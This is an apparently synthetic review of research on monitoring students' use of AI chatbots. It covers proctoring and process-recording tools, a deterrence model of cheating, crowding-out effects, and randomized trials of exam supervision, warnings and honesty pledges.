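# Effects of Monitoring Student AI Use on Learning, Honesty and Trust

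## What is monitored and how it could change what students do

Monitoring students' work means observing how they produce it, as well as what they hand in. Teachers did this long before chatbots, by walking between the desks during exams. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes essays, code and solutions on request, has given them a new reason to do it, because they can no longer infer much from a finished assignment about who did the thinking. *AI Misuse in Education Is a Measurement Problem* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a loss of visibility into the steps that led to the finished work.

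Monitoring could restore part of that view and stop some cheating. It could also make students anxious, discourage them from asking questions, or weaken their own reasons for working honestly. The result depends at least as much on what students believe the monitoring can detect as on what it can actually detect.

### The forms of monitoring

Proctoring is the supervision of an exam by a person in the room, a person watching by webcam, or software. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) reports that the proctoring services in the online exams Balash and colleagues studied in 2021 tracked mouse movement, gaze and browsing, and that most of the students surveyed found this unnecessary and distracting. A proctor can catch a student who opens a chatbot on the exam computer, and perhaps one who keeps glancing at a phone, but can't see how that student wrote the term's coursework.

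Process recording keeps the keystrokes, pastes and edit history behind an essay or program. Provena, the tool that Tran and colleagues studied in an introductory programming course, is an add-on to a code editor. The instructor sees the submitted program with typed passages in green and pasted ones in yellow, and can drag a slider to replay how the file grew. Provena does not record a chatbot conversation on a phone, so a student can read an answer there and type it in, though this still leaves traces. In earlier work on the same course, instructors labelled some submissions highly suspicious. Most of the students who submitted them had typed their code, but they had spent little active time on it and had written it straight through from top to bottom. This is indirect evidence, and a well-prepared honest student might produce the same pattern.

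Chat records are stored conversations between a student and an AI system that a teacher or school may be able to read. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a study of school classrooms, describes teachers who wrote the chatbot's instructions and then reviewed the transcripts to check that students were using it properly. Chat records are the most direct evidence of AI use on this list, since the teacher can read both the request and the reply. But they cover only the chatbot that the school provides, and they don't show what the student does with the answer after closing the chat.

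A learning dashboard summarises data about a student's study for the student, the teacher or both. Davalos and Zhang note that many commercial dashboards display grades, time spent and how often a student logs in. A teacher can conclude almost nothing about AI use from these measures, since a student who spent an hour on a task may have spent it thinking or using a chatbot. Teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted a dashboard based on students' conversations with AI, which would show who was struggling and which step of a worksheet each student had reached. They also wanted to avoid excessive monitoring and more information than they could use.

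Device monitoring software scans activity on school devices or accounts and sends alerts to staff. It can cover searches, messages, emails and documents. Gaggle and GoGuardian sell such products to American school districts. *Smart technology in the classroom* (Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how some products use machine learning to flag worrying phrases and alert school officials. The software may reveal that a student opened a chatbot on a school laptop, but whether that broke a rule depends on the assignment. It cannot detect chatbot use on a personal phone with a home connection.

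Some teachers require students to declare their AI use. A declaration can cover every device, including the student's phone, but it contains only what the student decides to admit.

### Notice and data locality

Any of these forms of monitoring can vary in notice and transparency. Notice is what a school tells students about monitoring before or while it happens. Monitoring is transparent when students know what it records, who sees the record and what that person uses it for. Giving notice doesn't guarantee transparency. Instructors had introduced Provena to their class, but only 56% of the students who answered Tran and colleagues' survey agreed that they understood what data it collected. Some thought it only counted keystrokes.

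Data locality refers to where the records are stored and who controls them. They may be on the student's own device, or with the school or an outside company, and this can change over the course of a single essay. *NIRVANA* (2026), a research dataset on essay writing with ChatGPT, came from a writing program that logged every keystroke, paste and exchange with the chatbot. The program kept the log on the writer's machine until the writer submitted the essay, then sent it to the researchers' server. The researchers could therefore see all of a writer's false starts, but only after the essay was submitted.

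### Four outcomes and how studies measure them

Cheating here means getting help that the rules forbid. It is the hardest outcome to measure because people hide it. Researchers can ask students, but they will probably get an undercount, because very few respondents wrote openly about their own unauthorised help even in the anonymous Provena survey. They can also infer cheating from scores or logs, though these can have other explanations. Or they can set up a task in which they know the true answer and can observe each false report, but such a task is less like school.

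Self-regulated learning is planning, checking and adjusting one's own study. Researchers can study it through questionnaires or chat logs. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, sorted the messages that 98 German pupils sent to an AI mathematics tutor. On average, a pupil used 72.9% of their relevant messages to ask for help and 18.1% to plan the work, but only 5.7% to check their own understanding and 3.4% to judge the tutor's reply. (An AI model sorted the messages, and humans were still checking its work.) *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) reports a similar split in 880 messages, of which 82% were requests, 6% were checks and 2% were evaluations. Both sets of figures probably understate self-regulation, because chat logs don't record what pupils think before they type.

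Research on help-seeking distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, where a student asks for a hint or an explanation in order to understand, from executive help-seeking, where a student asks for the finished answer. *Antecedents and consequences of academic help-seeking in online STEM learning* measures the second with questionnaire items such as "I usually want someone to just give me the answer". The same questionnaire also measures avoidance, where a student gives up on the work rather than ask anyone. A meta-analysis of 108 studies of college students, led by Carlton Fong, found higher achievement among those who sought instrumental help and lower achievement among those who sought executive help, as Gordon (2023) reports in *TXST study examines how students seek academic support*. These are correlations, and struggling students may ask for answers because they are already behind.

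Students' stated intentions are a poor guide to what they ask for. Among the German pupils, executive requests made up 46.4% of the requests from those who had ticked "just give me the final answers" beforehand, against 19.2% for the rest. But Abdelghani and colleagues found no significant link between the more studious intentions and the matching behaviour. A survey on how monitoring affects help-seeking could therefore miss a change that would appear in the logs, or find one that never happened.

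Studies usually measure trust with a survey, and the answers depend heavily on whom or what respondents are asked about. In the Provena survey, 78% of respondents trusted the instructor to use the data fairly, but 50% worried that the tool might misread their normal coding habits as suspicious. Economists often measure trust through behaviour instead, using a trust game. One player receives some money and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount the first player sends is the measure of trust.

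### The deterrence model

The usual case for monitoring rests on a simple calculation. Let b be what a student gains by cheating, p the chance of getting caught as the student sees it, and F the penalty. Let c be the moral cost, meaning the guilt or loss of self-respect that cheating would bring, on the same scale as the gain. The student cheats if

b − pF > c.

Monitoring is supposed to work by raising p, the perceived chance of being caught. People therefore have to know about monitoring for it to deter them, and even a dummy camera may deter quite well. Researchers tested the role of belief at an American telemarketing firm whose 768 callers could earn bonuses by inflating the pledges they reported. The company altered the number of bad calls it reported back to callers so that checking looked rarer than it was, according to *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* in MIT Sloan Management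 Review. Many callers performed worse when monitoring seemed to slacken, according to Herz and Zihlmann's summary in *Adverse effects of control?* (2025).

A weak point of the model is its assumption that c stays the same when p rises. Monitoring could also lower c, the moral cost, by making the student feel distrusted or treat honesty as the school's job. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

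| | Before monitoring | After monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from cheating, b | 10 | 10 |
| Believed chance of getting caught, p | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty, F | 60 | 60 |
| Expected penalty, pF | 3 | 4.8 |
| Net gain, b − pF | 7 | 5.2 |
| Moral cost, c | 8 | 5 |
| Choice | stays honest (7 < 8) | cheats (5.2 > 5) |

Monitoring made cheating less profitable, but it still led an honest student to cheat. In general, it pushes a student towards cheating whenever the moral cost, c, falls by more than F times the rise in p. Here c falls by 3, while the added deterrence is 60 × 0.03, or 1.8. The outcome is sensitive to p, however. If p had risen to 0.09, the net gain would have been 4.6 and the student would have stayed honest, even with the lower moral cost.

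Other students in the same class would respond differently. A student whose moral cost stays at 6 cheats before monitoring (7 > 6) and stops afterwards (5.2 < 6), as the school hoped. A student with no scruples cheats both before and after, and would continue until p exceeded one in six. Weak monitoring can therefore fail to deter the most determined cheats while leading some students with a conscience to stop cheating and others to start.

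False flags, warnings about students who did nothing wrong, also weaken deterrence. If an honest student expects to be punished with probability q, cheating raises the expected penalty by only (p − q)F instead of pF. With p at 0.08 and q at 0.02, the net gain from cheating rises from 5.2 to 6.4, and the student with a moral cost of 6 cheats again.

### Crowding out

Crowding out is the idea that outside control can weaken a person's own reasons for behaving well. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that workers who have an unwritten understanding with their employer read closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and cut their effort. He expected this to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring where the relationship is personal, but expected the disciplining effect to be stronger where the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market. By that reasoning,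 monitoring is more likely to reduce students' effort in a seminar of twelve than in a lecture course of six hundred.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on whether control makes people do less. One player chose how much to give another, who could first set a minimum. Many players who would have given well above the minimum gave less when the other player set one.

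Later experiments narrowed the claim. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews them and reports that the loss of goodwill does not always cancel the gain from discipline, that fewer people cut their effort in online experiments than in laboratory ones, and that these negative effects disappear when people see the monitoring as legitimate. The last result may matter most for schools, because most students expect exams to be supervised but may not think it legitimate for a teacher to read their conversations with a chatbot.

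Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment measured performance and trust separately. Their participants, nearly all students, moved sliders on a screen for pay, and either another participant or an algorithm decided whether they had to reach a minimum to earn anything. Control by a person raised performance, but afterwards the controlled workers were less likely to send that person any money in a trust game. Control by the algorithm had neither effect. Monitoring software may still reduce trust in schools, because a teacher or school chooses to install it and students know that.

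Most of this work is about effort, but the c in the model is about honesty, which two studies address more directly. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found that sending online workers an ethics code reduced misconduct, but that most of the benefit disappeared when the workers were also told they were being monitored. In the research summarised in downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, monitored employees were more likely to break rules, including by cheating on a test, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. Both studies support the idea that monitoring lowers c, but neither involved students or gave a figure for the fall that a school could put into the formula.

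### Planning, experimenting and asking questions

Monitoring may affect learning even where nobody cheats. One possible benefit is that a record of the work can give students a reason to do it themselves. One student in the Provena course reasoned that retyping an AI answer took more effort than learning the material. Others liked having proof that their code was their own. A teacher who can replay the writing of an essay or read a chat can also find the step where a student went wrong, and a student who reviews the same record may plan the next piece better.

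The danger is a chilling effect, in which people avoid permitted behaviour because someone may be watching. Beginners learn to program by trying things that fail. In the Provena survey, 14% said that recording made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes, and one student "felt like I needed to be right the first time". This group may include the students who most need to make mistakes. Their fear was also mistaken, because instructors using Provena treat a messy history as a sign of honest work. Explaining this more clearly to students might have removed some of the fear.

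*Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) points out that asking for help is part of a student's role, yet teachers and classmates may take it as proof that the student failed to benefit from the lesson. A private chatbot lets students ask without being seen, but sending the transcripts to the teacher brings back the risk of being judged, especially for students with the most basic questions. Such a student might ask better questions, ask fewer, or move to a personal account that the school can't see. If the student moved, the school's transcripts would show fewer requests for answers even though the student had changed only which chatbot they used.

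### Why a lower score under supervision is not proof of cheating

When scores drop after a school introduces supervision, earlier cheating may explain some of the drop. But supervision can also lower scores by causing anxiety or removing help that the rules had allowed, and the supervised exam may be harder, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much students cheated before.

Control can lower performance even in tasks where cheating cannot raise it. Herz and Zihlmann paid online workers a flat $1 to read details off 20 pictures, then offered them a second set. For the second set, a randomly chosen group could lose the payment if they declared more than 8 pictures unreadable. Cheating meant skipping pictures or typing nonsense, which could only reduce the number of correct answers. The rule still lowered performance by 5.5% on average, and by 8.7% among workers who had spent more time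 than most on the first set. Performance fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and did not change significantly on the easiest third.

A teacher who saw that pattern in exam results might well take it as evidence of cheating, reasoning that students look up the hard questions and answer the easy ones themselves. The exam trials use random assignment, which can show that supervision caused scores to fall. Showing how much of the fall was due to cheating requires separate evidence, such as a direct record of students looking up answers.

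## Randomized trials of exam supervision

Trials that decide by lot who takes an exam under supervision usually measure how far the unsupervised average exceeds the supervised one. That gap can mix several effects:

gap = C + A − E

Supervision can lower exam scores by stopping cheating and by making students nervous, and it can raise them by making students concentrate. An 8-point gap between unsupervised and supervised scores could come entirely from cheating, or it could be 5 points from cheating plus 4 from nerves, minus 1 for concentration.

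### Trials in graded exams

*Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024) reports a randomized trial in an introductory macroeconomics course at a large public university in Illinois. The trial took place in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Each student took three online midterms with 30 multiple-choice questions each. They took one of the three, chosen at random, in a classroom with a human proctor, and they knew in advance which one. The rules allowed notes and textbooks in every exam but forbade help from other people. Of the 1,159 students in the course, 567 let the researchers use their records.

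Supervision lowered scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 (reported in the paper as 7.8%). The reduction grew from about 5 points on the first exam to 8 on the second and 10 on the third.

| Exam | Unsupervised mean | Supervised mean | Students with no score for their supervised exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.6 | 85.3 | 0 of 181 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 74.9 | 25 of 194 |
| 3 | 90.6 | 80.4 | 41 of 192 |

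(The paper's text puts the second gap at 16%, but that figure appears to include the difficulty of the exam itself, on which unsupervised students also did worse than usual.)

The missing scores in the last column are a problem for the trial. Almost nobody in the sample missed an unsupervised exam, but 13% of one group and 21% of another have no score for their supervised exam. If these were mostly students who expected to do badly with a proctor in the room, the true effect was larger than 7.8 points. The low consent rate adds to the uncertainty, since students who had cheated may have been less willing to share their records.

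*Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?* (Vazquez and Chiang, 2021) reports the larger effect, from two earlier field experiments in which unsupervised students scored over 11% higher on average. Live proctors in a face-to-face class had a much larger effect than web-based proctors in an online class, but the classes differed as well as the proctors, so this doesn't show that a person in the room deters cheating better than a webcam. Vazquez and Sarmiento Barbieri (2018) appear to describe the same experiments, with 495 microeconomics students in 2017, in a conference abstract with the same main title. They concluded that most of the cheating was students on the course helping each other. That might explain the difference between the classes, because students who meet every week can more easily arrange to share answers.

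In *Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams*, Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues (2023) randomized a lighter form of supervision. Students took the same closed-book online final in an introductory microeconomics course, except that some had to keep a webcam on in a Google Meet call. The students on camera scored significantly lower, even after the researchers adjusted for gender, degree, instructor, previous score and whether students were repeating the course.

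*Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2018) studied 97 students on a three-week online course in medical terminology. Each student took four closed-book quizzes, two of them with software that filmed the student and blocked other websites. Scores did not differ significantly on the first two quizzes, but unsupervised students scored 7 points higher on the third and 9 points higher on the fourth. They also took longer from the second quiz onwards, as one would expect if they were looking up answers.

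The study included 97 students, but its evidence is weaker than that sample size suggests because the researchers assigned the order of supervised and unsupervised quizzes to six whole class sections, not to individuals. Some of the score gap may also come from blocked websites, which would lower scores even if nobody watched the recordings. The gap was widest among pre-medical students, who need high grades, but there were fewer than ten of them, all in sections with the same quiz order.

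Both here and in the Illinois course, the gap grew over the term. Students may have become better at cheating, or the later material may have been harder, which could have given students more reason to cheat or made the supervised ones more nervous.

*Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams* (2016) compared two groups of students who took the same exams in the same course with the same instructor, one watched by a web-based proctor and the other unwatched. The unwatched group scored slightly higher, though not significantly, and took significantly longer. In a survey afterwards, they also reported more opportunity to cheat. The abstract describes an experimental group and a control group but doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The extra time could reflect cheating, but students without a proctor may also just feel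 less hurried.

### The pooled estimate

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Unsupervised people scored an average of 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised people (d = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be 2 points. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the average unsupervised person outscores about 58% of the supervised ones.

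That effect is small, and much smaller than the one in Illinois. Scores on the Illinois exams had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points, so a drop of 7.8 points is roughly d = 0.7. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference, because answers in economics and medical terminology are easy to look up. The pooled studies include many kinds of ability test, and Steger and colleagues found significantly smaller gaps where the answers were hard to find online.

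*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis in which neither the stakes of the test nor countermeasures against cheating made a significant difference. The paper also reviews 15 studies published since 2018, most of them about university exams. Supervised scores were lower in 9 of the 14 that compared scores, but only one of the 15 studies compared separate, randomly formed groups, and it measured cheating instead of scores.

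Even when the average gap is small, individual students' results can differ a good deal. In five of the pooled studies, with 1,280 participants, the correlation between supervised and unsupervised results was only 0.58, so many people changed places in the ranking. More reassuringly, Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, found that scores were highly correlated among nearly 2,000 students who took both kinds of exam in spring 2020, before and after their courses moved online. But a high correlation doesn't rule out cheating, because if every student gained 8 points from it, the ranking would stay the same.

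### Anxiety or cheating

The Illinois researchers tried to find out how much of the score gap they found was due to anxiety. They used a questionnaire to rate students' test anxiety from 1 to 5. Supervision lowered scores by about 4 points for the least anxious students and about 11 for the most anxious. If supervision only stopped cheating, there would be no obvious reason for it to lower anxious students' scores more.

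If cheating accounts for 4 points in every group and nerves explain the rest, nerves would make up nearly half of the average drop of 7.8 points. That is a rough upper guess, because fewer than one student in ten was in the low-anxiety group and the difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level. The paper's estimates imply a loss of about 2.3 points even for a student who scores 1, the lowest possible score on the anxiety questionnaire, although the paper suggests that a student with no test anxiety would lose nothing under supervision.

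A more basic problem is that the researchers randomized supervision but not anxiety. Anxious students may cheat more because they expect to fail, and would then also lose more when a proctor stops them. The results by past grades are just as ambiguous. Students with low grade averages lost about 12 points, against 4 for those with high averages. The students with low averages had the most to gain from a friend's answers, but Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues think they are also more prone to anxiety when a proctor is present.

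Alguacil and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, attributing their gap more to dishonesty than to anxiety or differences between the students. They argue partly that the gap must reflect cheating because the webcam was the only difference between the groups. That doesn't follow, since a webcam can also make students nervous. Their check on other possible causes supports their conclusion better.

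The two trials may not conflict. In a closed-book exam, an unsupervised student can gain by opening the textbook. The Illinois students were allowed to do that anyway, so C should be larger in the closed-book exam. Supervision by video call also changes an exam less than a trip to a supervised classroom does, so A should be smaller with the video call.

Supervising a test on which cheating barely helps isolates nerves more cleanly, because C is then close to zero and the gap is A − E. One experiment in Scherrer and colleagues' review comes close to this. It randomly assigned American adults to a webcam group or an unsupervised group and gave both groups two tests. One used questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, and participants could look up the answers. The other used Raven's matrices, abstract pattern puzzles that were hard to search for.

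The unsupervised group outscored the webcam group only on the test with answers that could be looked up. If nerves explained the gap, the webcam group should have scored lower on both tests. People on camera did react more negatively to being monitored, but that doesn't show that discomfort lowered their scores. The statistical evidence for the gap was weak, and only about half of the people assigned to a group provided complete data.

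That experiment had low stakes, so participants may have been less nervous than in a real exam. The same review lists three high-stakes studies in which job applicants or members of the Norwegian armed forces took reasoning tests both with and without a supervisor on site. Average scores did not differ in any of them. Because the same people took both versions, practice may have hidden some of the drop from nerves if the supervised test came second. Still, an 8-point drop from nerves alone would be surprising. Cheating probably explains most of the gap on easily searchable exams, though nerves may well lower the most anxious students' scores by several points.

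### Fear of false flags

Supervision software gives honest students an extra worry, because it may flag them for looking away from the screen or for a window that opens unexpectedly. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 American undergraduates who took all their exams in autumn 2020 under Proctorio, a program that records the student and marks unusual behaviour for later review. One student worried a little about closing an email tab that popped up during the exam, and another thought that looking into the distance might be seen as cheating.

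The correlation between students' fear of being falsely flagged and their exam results was practically zero. General anxiety about supervised exams was associated with slightly lower scores, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24. But its link with final exam scores was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how anxious students were about tests in general. This suggests that anxiety about Proctorio mostly reflects anxiety about exams.

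The study can't show whether supervision itself lowers scores, because everyone in it was supervised. A further analysis found that anxiety did not help predict final exam scores, but the analysis adjusted for scores on the midterms, which students had also taken under Proctorio. If anxiety had lowered scores on every exam, that adjustment would have hidden the effect. The students who answered the survey also had better results than those who did not, so the survey may have missed some of the worst affected.

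Students can find supervision stressful and still accept it. In autumn 2023, Woldeab and Brothen (2024, *Exploring the Impact*) ran a follow-up survey of 321 students in a similar course. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), students gave an average rating of 3.57 to the statement that Proctorio made them anxious and 3.70 to the statement that it was fair to them. Their fairness ratings rose over the course's four exams.

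### Field studies that measured cheating directly

All the exam trials above infer cheating from scores or timing. *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students' Cheating* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured it directly in four field studies that randomly assigned university students to take an exam with or without a teacher supervising. Students cheated less without the teacher, which is the opposite of what the deterrence model predicts. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

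*OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity* (King, 2024), a University of Toronto news article, describes research with more than 700 second-year students. The cheating rate was as low as 7.9% in unsupervised exams, compared with 22.7% in supervised ones, and the pattern was similar in all four studies. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trust, and their result fits crowding out.

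But the comparison was with ordinary supervision by a teacher, which students may not find very threatening. Another field experiment, which also tested honesty declarations, found that close monitoring eliminated copying between neighbours in an exam room. Perhaps any supervision makes students feel distrusted, but only close supervision raises the chance of getting caught enough to outweigh that effect. Nobody has shown this directly, and the two experiments are hard to compare because they took place in different settings and measured cheating differently.

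The result is also hard to reconcile with the higher scores of unsupervised students in online exams. Trust may do less to prevent cheating in those exams because cheating is much easier. A student who takes an online exam alone can search the web or message a friend throughout.

### What capable chatbots change

Most of these trials took place before students could use a chatbot to answer exam questions. The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2001 and 2017, and Alessio and colleagues published theirs in 2018. Alguacil and colleagues began their webcam trial in response to the pandemic, so it probably also predates ChatGPT. The Illinois exams took place after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers did not record whether anyone used it. The warning students read before each exam mentioned phones, email and social media, but not AI.

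In the 2017 experiments, students who cheated mostly had to find a classmate willing to share answers. A student with a chatbot doesn't need a classmate's help. Shuffling the questions for each student slows down friends comparing answers, but not a student using a chatbot.

Chatbots also undermine the advice Steger and colleagues drew from their results, to keep unsupervised testing for tasks that are difficult to search online. A chatbot can solve a problem that nobody has posted on the internet. The old gaps on reasoning and problem-solving tests were small partly because cheating was difficult, so they probably understate what unsupervised students could gain now. The change should be smaller for vocabulary and other facts, which students could already look up.

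Timing has also become less useful as evidence of cheating. Unsupervised students in the older studies often took longer, which researchers saw as a possible sign that they were searching for answers. Copying a question into a chatbot may well be quicker than working it out, so a student who cheats this way could finish early.

Scherrer and colleagues ran the closest thing to a trial under current conditions between April and June 2025. They paid German adults a fixed fee to take an online intelligence test of about two hours. They randomly assigned those willing to appear on camera to a recorded group of 74 or an unrecorded group of 75. Another 77 people, who had refused to be filmed, took the test unrecorded.

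Supervision had no significant overall effect on scores. The recorded group did slightly worse on memory tasks and slightly better on reasoning and speed, but no individual difference between the two randomized groups was significant. The groups were small, and by chance 46% of the recorded group had a university degree, compared with 21% of the unrecorded group. Adjusting for education and employment did not change the overall pattern.

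The researchers also found no sign of cheating with AI, since the verbal reasoning and idea-generation tasks seemed to measure the same abilities in every group. This is only mildly reassuring for schools, because participants earned the same fee whatever they scored and so had little reason to cheat. A few individual cheats would also hardly show up in a comparison of groups.

The videos provide a more direct count, but only of certain kinds of cheating. Three of the 74 recorded participants (4%) clearly cheated, by writing notes or using a phone. One kept the phone almost entirely hidden and revealed it only by briefly raising it above the desk. The researchers did not record anyone's screen, so a participant using a chatbot in another window would have looked the same on video as one reading the next question.

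## Randomized trials of warnings, honesty pledges and caught-cheating notices

Putting a proctor in the room changes several things at once, so it is hard to separate cheating from nerves in the exam trials. Sending students a message can change only their beliefs and feelings, while the exam and the real chance of getting caught stay the same. If monitoring deters cheating by raising p, the perceived chance of getting caught, a believable warning should reduce cheating even if nobody watches more closely.

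### Warning everyone and warning those caught

Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, tested warnings and caught-cheating notices on students who did their homework in Excel. The researchers embedded a unique identifier for each student so they could recognise work pasted from another student's file. Warning students that instructors could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling students that they had been caught and were on a watch list reduced later attempts to cheat by at least 65%, with the size of the reduction depending on the class and sample.

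The experiment took place in 2019 in four finance, management and accounting classes at a large public university, according to Georgia Tech's *In Online Courses, Catching Cheaters May be More Effective Than Warning Them*. In the finance and management courses, cheating fell by 80% to 90% in later semesters, before the instructors had started policing them. Dench took this as a sign of a changed culture, but it may also reflect the courses' reputation, since students tell each other which courses catch cheaters. The researchers could not separate the effect of the emails from word of mouth.

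The general warning may have failed because students didn't read it, and nobody could confirm that they had. A school that relies on a paragraph in the syllabus has the same problem. If students didn't read the warning, its failure is weak evidence on whether believing that cheating is detectable deters them.

Tracking students only after they are caught can also make a notice look more effective than it is. If students copy one assignment in three at random, everyone caught on one assignment copied it, but only about a third of them would copy the next. Cheating in this group would appear to fall by two thirds even if nobody told them they had been caught. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of students they caught but did not tell.

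In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin (2023) studied 644 undergraduates on a programming course at a French business school during the 2020 lockdown, when all exams moved online without supervision. Students took five short tests, worth 10% of the grade, and a final exam worth 90%. The instructors allowed collaboration on the first four tests but not on the fifth or the final. By comparing the code submitted for the fifth test, the researchers identified 230 students who had probably worked together.

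Every student then received an email about the exam rules and penalties. A few minutes later, a randomly chosen half of the suspects received a second message saying they had been identified and placed on a watch list. It imposed no punishment, but warned that the same behaviour in the final would be punished.

In the final, about 14% of the students who had not been suspects cheated. Having cheated on the fifth test raised the probability of cheating by 25% to 30%, but the personal warning brought it down to 3% to 5% below the rate for non-suspects. If these are percentage points, as is usual in such analyses, about 40% of the unwarned suspects and 10% of the warned ones cheated. The results are preliminary, but they are the best evidence that a personal notice itself changes behaviour, because both groups of suspects had the same history and received the same general email.

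The true effect could be larger, because a warned student who refuses to share answers also keeps an unwarned friend from copying, which narrows the measured gap between the groups.

### General warnings that did work

Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, found that a warning to everyone can also deter cheating. They ran two online final exams for a free algorithms course in India and randomly assigned students to see an honour code, a stern warning or neither. The honour code was a promise not to visit other websites. The warning listed three possible consequences of cheating, such as suspension of the student's course account. Students shown either text had to type out a one-sentence version of it before starting, which appeared as an image so that they couldn't copy and paste it.

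The researchers checked for cheating by looking for copied answers to a written question and by setting up a decoy website that listed the exam questions. The site had a button to reveal the answers, but they never appeared. In the first exam, 34% of students who saw neither an honour code nor a warning cheated, compared with 25% of those who saw the honour code and 15% of those who saw the warning. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with paid online workers, who could earn a bonus by visiting a website they were instructed to avoid.

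| Group | Cheated with no message | Cheated after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First exam, India | 34% | 15% |
| Second exam, India | 26% | 13% |
| Online workers, India | 42% | 18% |
| Online workers, United States | 19% | 10% |

The fall in the second, smaller exam was not significant at the 5% level, but the pattern is consistent. The honour code had no significant effect on cheating in any of the four groups. But among the Indian workers who cheated, only 10.5% of those who had seen the honour code admitted it afterwards, compared with 38% of those who had seen no message. A study that relied on self-reports would therefore have greatly exaggerated the honour code's benefit.

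OISE (2023), the University of Toronto's education institute, describes two field studies in which more than 1,500 students received a written reminder or none at the start of a real exam. The reminders covered the integrity policy, real cases of cheating or the consequences of cheating. They reduced cheating from 68% to 55% in supervised exams and from 52% to 24% in unsupervised ones. The groups were fairly small. According to EdCentral, 82 students in one of the unsupervised studies received no reminder and 85 received the policy. In a group of that size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

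A warning about Turnitin, a program that checks essays for copied text, was followed by a smaller drop. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a University of Botswana study in which plagiarism fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after students heard about the software, with the biggest drops among the most serious cases.

In *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating*, reminding Chinese college students of legal consequences before an exam made no significant difference to cheating, and neither did prompting them to think about honesty. The researchers suggest that students expected only mild punishment, and that supervisors often ignored cheating because they found it hard to prove.

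Timing and attention probably explain some of the disagreement. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues made students copy out the warning just before the exam, while Dench and Joyce's students got an email they could ignore, up to a week before the work was due. But the college students also got their reminder at exam time, so a school's reputation for acting on cheating probably matters too.

### Honesty pledges and reminders

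A pledge is supposed to raise c, how bad a student feels about cheating, and doesn't change the chance of getting caught. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) compared a signed honesty declaration with close monitoring in a single field experiment on undergraduate multiple-choice exams.

The researchers inferred copying from where students sat. Any two students on a course will give some of the same answers, including some of the same wrong ones. Students who sit far apart can't copy from each other, so the similarity of their answers shows how much agreement to expect without copying. If neighbours agree more than that, the excess points to copying. Under ordinary monitoring, at least 7.7% of pairs sitting next to each other in a row had copied, and pairs of weaker students copied more. The method can't detect cheating with a hidden phone or a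 sheet of notes.

Close monitoring eliminated copying. Signing the declaration doubled copying relative to the control group, to about 15% of pairs if the control group copied at the 7.7% rate.

Cagala and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why. The results suggested that the declaration had weakened the social norm of academic integrity, meaning students' sense that people around them don't cheat and disapprove of cheating. This could happen if students who have to promise not to cheat conclude that many others must be cheating. An earlier version of the study, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), also found evidence of reactance, the urge to resist when someone tries to restrict one's choices.

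The effect came from students of below-average ability. That fits the deterrence model, because weaker students gain more from a neighbour's answers. More of them are close to the point where cheating becomes worthwhile, so a small fall in c is enough to make them cheat.

The doubling doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, used a standard cheating game and found that a no-cheating declaration had no effect, whether it appealed to ethics or mentioned sanctions. Perhaps a pledge does more harm in an exam hall full of classmates, where it can weaken a shared norm.

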